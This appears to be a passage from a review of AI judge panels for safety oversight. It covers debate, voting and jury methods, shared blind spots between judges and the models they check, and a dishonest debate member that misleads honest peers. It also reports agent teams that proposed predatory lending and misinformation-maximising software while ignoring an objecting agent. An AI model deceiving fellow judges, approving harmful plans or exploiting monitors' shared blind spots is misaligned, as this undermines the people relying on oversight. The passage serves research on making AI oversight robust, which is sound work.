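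A single judge could also become stricter, so a fairer comparison uses a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. For psychological harm, this chance was about 0.84 for all four methods, so none was noticeably better than a single judge at telling harmful replies from safe ones. For privacy, a second opinion did help, raising the figure from 0.82 for a single judge to 0.85 with debate and 0.89 with a correcting second agent.

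This seems to conflict with Biskupski and Kleber's test, where second reviews failed. A likely reason is that their reviewer could replace the first verdict, whereas Luo and Laban's second agent had a weight of only 0.3, against 0.7 for the first.

Debate did better in a larger test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 11,100 human-labeled responses covering 12 attack methods. For each case, the system first chose five relevant aspects of safety that both sides had to argue about. A critic then argued that the response was unsafe, a defender answered, and a judge decided. One small model, Qwen3-14B, played all three roles.

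| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | $1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.70 | $2.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.72 | $4.66 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.76 | $9.03 |

The debate nearly matched GPT-4o for less than half the price, but it cost more than three times as much as one verdict from Qwen3-14B. Lin and colleagues don't include a vote over three such verdicts, though Luo and Laban's results suggest that a vote would have closed little of the gap. The labels may slightly favour GPT-4o, because reviewers rechecked a response when the scores from the first human reviewer, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model were far apart, so they were less likely to recheck mistakes that the first reviewer shared with both models.

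### Juries that must all approve

*Vibe Coding on Trial* tests unanimous approval, which is equivalent to the any-flag rule, on database queries written by AI models. Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 tasks, then judged all 492 queries. Running each query on ten databases showed whether it was correct, so these labels are much more reliable than labels for harm.

The study tried every possible jury of one to six models. It scored each jury by the share of correct queries minus the share of wrong queries it accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, and the best juries of two or three scored slightly higher. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones.

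If three judges each accepted 60% of the wrong queries independently, all three would accept only about 22% of them. The best juries of three accepted not much less than 60%, so their members must have approved many of the same wrong queries. Their small lead over the best single judge is also partly due to selection, because the study could pick from 15 possible pairs and 20 possible trios but only six single judges.

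A jury's membership mattered as much as its size. Juries that included the two strongest models, both from OpenAI's gpt-oss series, often ranked near the top, and those with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. One of the weaker models, CodeLlama 34B, couldn't tell its own good queries from its bad ones at all. These results come from code, where a judge can in principle work out the right answer, so they may not apply to disputes about what counts as harm.

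### Pairs that debate cultural norms

Judgments about manners are closer to safety judgments, because the same act can be acceptable in one country and offensive in another. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Each story came with a relevant norm, and the models had to decide whether the characters followed it, broke it or did neither. The task therefore tests how well models apply a written rule, much as a safety judge applies a written policy.

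Ki and colleagues formed all 21 pairs from seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The models in each pair answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, read the exchange and decided.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small models alone | 63.5–70.7% |
| Debate with a judge, average of 21 pairs | 76.3% |
| Debate with a judge, best pairs | 79.7% |
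| Gemma 2 27B alone | 79.2% |

The debates beat the better of the two small models in 20 of the 21 pairs. But the judge, Gemma 2 27B, was also part of each team, and if it is counted, only two of the 21 teams beat their best member. Giving the questions directly to Gemma 2 27B would have been simpler and usually more accurate.

The judge doesn't account for the whole improvement. In 19 of the 21 pairs, the small models' own answers became more accurate after they exchanged comments. In 20 of the 21 pairs, debate also did better than a small model that reviewed its own answer, so the gain probably doesn't come only from a second attempt. In another version, each model could choose between commenting on its partner's answer and reviewing its own. The best pair reached 80.4%, compared with 80.1% for Gemma 2 27B after it reviewed its own answer. Ki and colleagues chose that pair by its score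 on the test itself, so the 0.3-point lead may well be luck.

Debate also made accuracy somewhat more even across cultures. On average, the pairs were 97.2% as accurate on stories from each cultural group as on those from English-speaking countries, compared with 96.4% for Gemma 2 27B alone. This difference is small, but it was larger for stories from Orthodox Europe, Gemma's weakest group, where the figures were 95.0% and 92.8%. Such a gain might be useful in a safety panel that served many countries, even if the panel's overall accuracy didn't rise.

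### Mixed panels against human labels

Pinterest's system is the closest test of a mixed panel on real safety decisions. Dobi and colleagues compared leading models, individually and in a majority vote of three, with expert labels in two policy areas. The vote caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than a typical single model, as in the example with independent errors. It also closed most of the gap between a single model and a single human reviewer.

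Beating a typical model is easier than beating the best one. In one of the two areas, the panel's vote raised as few false alarms as the member with the fewest, and it caught more violations than either of the two members that rarely raised false alarms. That is an advantage for a company that wants few false alarms. A company that mainly wants to avoid misses might do better with the remaining member alone, even though it raised more false alarms. Pinterest keeps the absolute error rates confidential, so outsiders can't work out how a company would have to weigh misses against false alarms for the panel to be the better choice.

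The results on the election posts are less favourable to panels. Wang and colleagues had six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta label the posts, and used a majority vote of the best three for the final dataset of nearly 98,000. In a sample of 1,000 posts, the share of crowdworkers' labels that the models matched ranged from 68% for satire to 90% for speculation. A vote of five models slightly lowered agreement. The models in the best combinations agreed with one another more than people did, with an average alpha of 0.70 compared with 0.62. This isn't evidence that the models' labels are better, because models that learned from similar text could agree with one another and still differ from human readers.

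*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry for detecting harmful German tweets, in which nine voters based on different models decide each label by majority. Running nine compact voters at once takes 50 to 75 gigabytes of memory, and panels that include a model with 128 billion parameters take 240 to 530 gigabytes. A builder would want to know whether one large model could do as well on the same hardware.

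None of these studies answers that question for safety judgments, because none gives a mixed panel's best member as many calls as the whole panel. *DialogGuard* and the jailbreak debates come closest to controlling for extra calls, but they use copies of one model. Most of the judges are also small or old by late 2026 standards. A proper comparison would need labels from several trained reviewers and separate figures for misses and false alarms. It would also have to adjust the single judge's threshold, since a panel could otherwise appear better only because it was stricter.

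## Shared blind spots and unreliable members in oversight

The members of a panel may differ from one another and still resemble the model they check. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, so its true score is 70, and a model judge grades it without an answer key. The judge accepts every correct answer and any wrong answer it would also have given. It reports a score of 90 if it shares 20 of the chatbot's mistakes, and 75 if it shares only five.

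### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether real judges behave like this. Their measure of similarity, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to two models' answers and doesn't rise merely because both models are accurate.

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. On four-option questions, two models that are each right 80% of the time would by chance both choose the right answer on 64% of questions and the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply.

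An older measure counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong answers. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to the options. On a two-option question, if one model gives an option 51% and another gives it 49%, their top answers differ, but CAPA records about half an agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge, and the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71%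 of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

The 0.84 correlation overstates the bias, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy doesn't explain. The effect was usually weaker for larger judges. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Proving that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less able.

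Some leaderboards try to avoid bias by leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking, but that isn't enough if models with the same blind spots stay in. A company building a safety panel has a similar problem, since three judges from three developers could all make the same mistakes as its chatbot. When Zinner grouped models by the questions they failed, the groups had almost no relation to who developed the models. The company would therefore have to test each judge on mistakes its chatbot is known to make.

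### A supervisor that differs from its student

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from examples labeled by a smaller one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tried it with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
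| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or correctly trained student right | 89.2% |

The student ended up better than its supervisor, and it gained more when the two had been less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in their accuracy. Much of the raw correlation therefore comes from some supervisors being further ahead of their students.

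Goel and colleagues attribute the rest to knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks. A student trained on the supervisor's answers got 42.2% of the questions right that the supervisor had answered correctly and a student trained on correct answers had missed. Some of that may be luck, because two training runs of the same model can differ on borderline questions. The 89.2% ceiling has the same weakness as any oracle accuracy.

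### Do abler models share more blind spots?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on public leaderboards. This is a concern because people may rely more on model judges as mistakes become harder for them to spot, and those judges may be more likely to share the mistakes.

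The CAPA similarity measure doesn't adjust for differences in question difficulty, which accounted for the typical similarity between models in Zinner's data. Goel and colleagues checked for this effect and found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so the cause of the trend remains in dispute.

If a judge misses a mistake because it learned the same false belief as the chatbot, a judge with different training might catch it. If it misses the mistake because the question is hard, the company needs a more capable judge or outside help, such as a proof checker.

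### Eight AI reviewers for one paper

Peer review gives a more realistic test with newer models. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best.

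The full panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. If one model scores about as well as one human reviewer, the other seven together added only as much as 1.4 to 2 more reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

Even with their comments pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. People also miss much of what other people notice. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) combines the comments of all of a paper's reviewers into one list of issues. A single reviewer raises about 20% of the list and a committee of three or four about 57%, so the committee misses about 43% even though its own comments helped make up the list. The two studies may count issues differently, but the comparison suggests that the correlated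 scores are stronger evidence against the panel than the missed weaknesses are.

Wei and colleagues then took the models through the later stages of peer review, in which reviewers read the authors' reply, discuss the paper and pass it to an area chair, who decides. The models' shared errors persisted. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to human ratings.

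Newsroom America also describes a test in which nine models each acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, reminders of missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None both made the reviewers independent and improved the panel's scores.

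Human panels have a similar problem. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study in which two panels rated the same 65 medical grant proposals. The panels agreed only weakly (kappa of 0.23), and it made no difference whether members discussed the proposals or just averaged their scores.

These results all measure agreement with people, who may be wrong. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in most cases. The AI judge may have favored reviews like its own, but that can't explain the editors' preference. Some of the weaknesses that only humans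 raised may therefore be trivial or mistaken, and the main count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models noticed.

The human reviews that models are compared against may be partly AI-written. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an estimate that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8% of the reviews for one 2024 conference. Such reviews would make models appear to agree with people more than they do.

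Planted errors make a better test because the researchers know the right answer. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four models 200 articles published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and then versions with one serious flaw added to each. The models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. One model also recommended major revision or rejection for all 200 originals, so a panel that acted on any member's objection would have sent back every article.

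### When one member is dishonest

A team may also include a member that tries to mislead the others, for example because an attacker controls it. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five-round debates between three models. It compared three copies of one model with teams in which a different model replaced one copy. The newcomer was either honest or instructed to defend a wrong answer. The table shows the final accuracy of the original model's copies, excluding the newcomer's answers.

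| Original model and test | Three copies | With an honest newcomer | With a dishonest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

In all three settings, a dishonest newcomer brought the team none of the gain that an honest one would have. The GPT-4.1 team still did almost as well as a team of copies, but both Llama teams did much worse than theirs. The gain from an honest newcomer may come more from its ability than from variety. The newcomer in the first two rows was gpt-oss-120b, which is newer than Llama 3.1 70B and probably much better at mathematics, so using it alone might have worked as well.

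Nilayam and colleagues calculate the probability of dishonesty above which adding a newcomer does more harm than good. This break-even probability is the gain from an honest newcomer divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a dishonest one. The break-even probabilities are 98%, 88% and 77%, in the order of the table.

These break-even probabilities are too reassuring for the two Llamas, because they are based on the share of changed answers that end up wrong. Among copies of Llama 3.1 70B, that share was already 89%, so it could hardly rise. The dishonest newcomer did harm by making the others change their answers more often, 44% of the time in the first exchange instead of 12%. Based on final accuracy, the break-even probabilities are 59%, 96% and 34%. A company that trusts its suppliers would still put the risk of a dishonest newcomer well below these levels. But the calculation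 gives equal weight to losing a right answer and failing to gain one, and a safety team may consider the loss worse.

A different model can also protect a team that already has a dishonest member. In another experiment, one of three copies was dishonest, and the researchers replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They counted how often at least one honest member ended up wrong on questions that all honest members had initially answered correctly.

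| Original model and test | Three honest copies | One copy dishonest | One copy dishonest, honest newcomer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The new model more than offset the damage in mathematics and offset about two thirds of it in science. But its own answers count in this test, so part of the improvement may come from replacing a member that was easy to mislead rather than from protecting the remaining honest copy.

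With GPT-4.1, making the dishonest member's argument more elaborate made no consistent difference. But the questions had checkable answers, and there was only one attacker, which used no subtle deception. A false argument about whether a reply is harmful could be much harder to refute.

### Teams of well-behaved agents

A team can behave worse than its members would alone, even if nobody has tampered with them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advised a client on a problem based on a real US enforcement case. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a policy for treating possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

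A model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and ethics, defined as adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The software had measurable results, such as the share of sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business value and lower on ethics.

One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because it regarded this as predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed marketing loans with automatic refinancing to people in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

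Single agents refused more often, but that explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters, who didn't know which system wrote each proposal, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. On the software team, one agent proposed a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible, and its reviewer approved the proposal despite having written a more balanced program itself. Adding more review didn't close the gap.

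The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and nearly disappeared in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models.

None of these teams mixed different models, so the study can't show whether mixing would help. It is more informative about how to organise a panel. If every judge reads the whole reply and votes separately, no judge works on just a fragment, and the others can't exclude a judge that objects.

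### Resilience as a reason for mixing

A company might accept a mixed panel that is usually slightly less accurate if it is less likely to fail completely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of any given model. If the company relies on one model, or on three copies of it, the attacker has a 5% chance of controlling the whole check. If it uses three different models and the attacker's chances of controlling each are independent, the attacker has only a 0.7% chance of controlling a majority.

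The protection depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. The attacker has a 14.3% chance of controlling at least one of the three models, and in a debate, one may be enough to mislead the others, so a mixed debate could be easier to attack than a single model. In a majority vote without discussion, a compromised judge controls only its own vote, though that vote still decides the outcome when the other two disagree.

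A mixed panel's resilience also has to justify any loss of everyday accuracy. Suppose a single judge normally misses 4% of harmful replies and a mixed panel misses 6%. When a new jailbreak appears, the single judge misses 90% of the harmful replies that involve it, while the panel misses only 20% because the jailbreak fools just one member. Overall, the panel misses fewer harmful replies once the jailbreak accounts for more than about 3% of them.

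That figure rises if the jailbreak might fool the whole panel as badly as it fools the single judge:

| Chance that the jailbreak fools the whole panel | Share of harmful replies above which the panel is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 22% |

Some attacks do work on several models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper, reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made models fail together more than four times as often.

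Average accuracy can hide failures that all members share. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight AI systems corrupted records to repair. Either all eight received the same corrupted version of a record, or each received a version drawn separately. The average failure rate barely changed, from 59.2% with separate versions to 59.9% with the same one, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The result fell short of the experiment's own standard for confirmation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A company that wants a mixed panel for resilience should still test for shared failures by attacking the panel and counting the harmful replies that every member misses.
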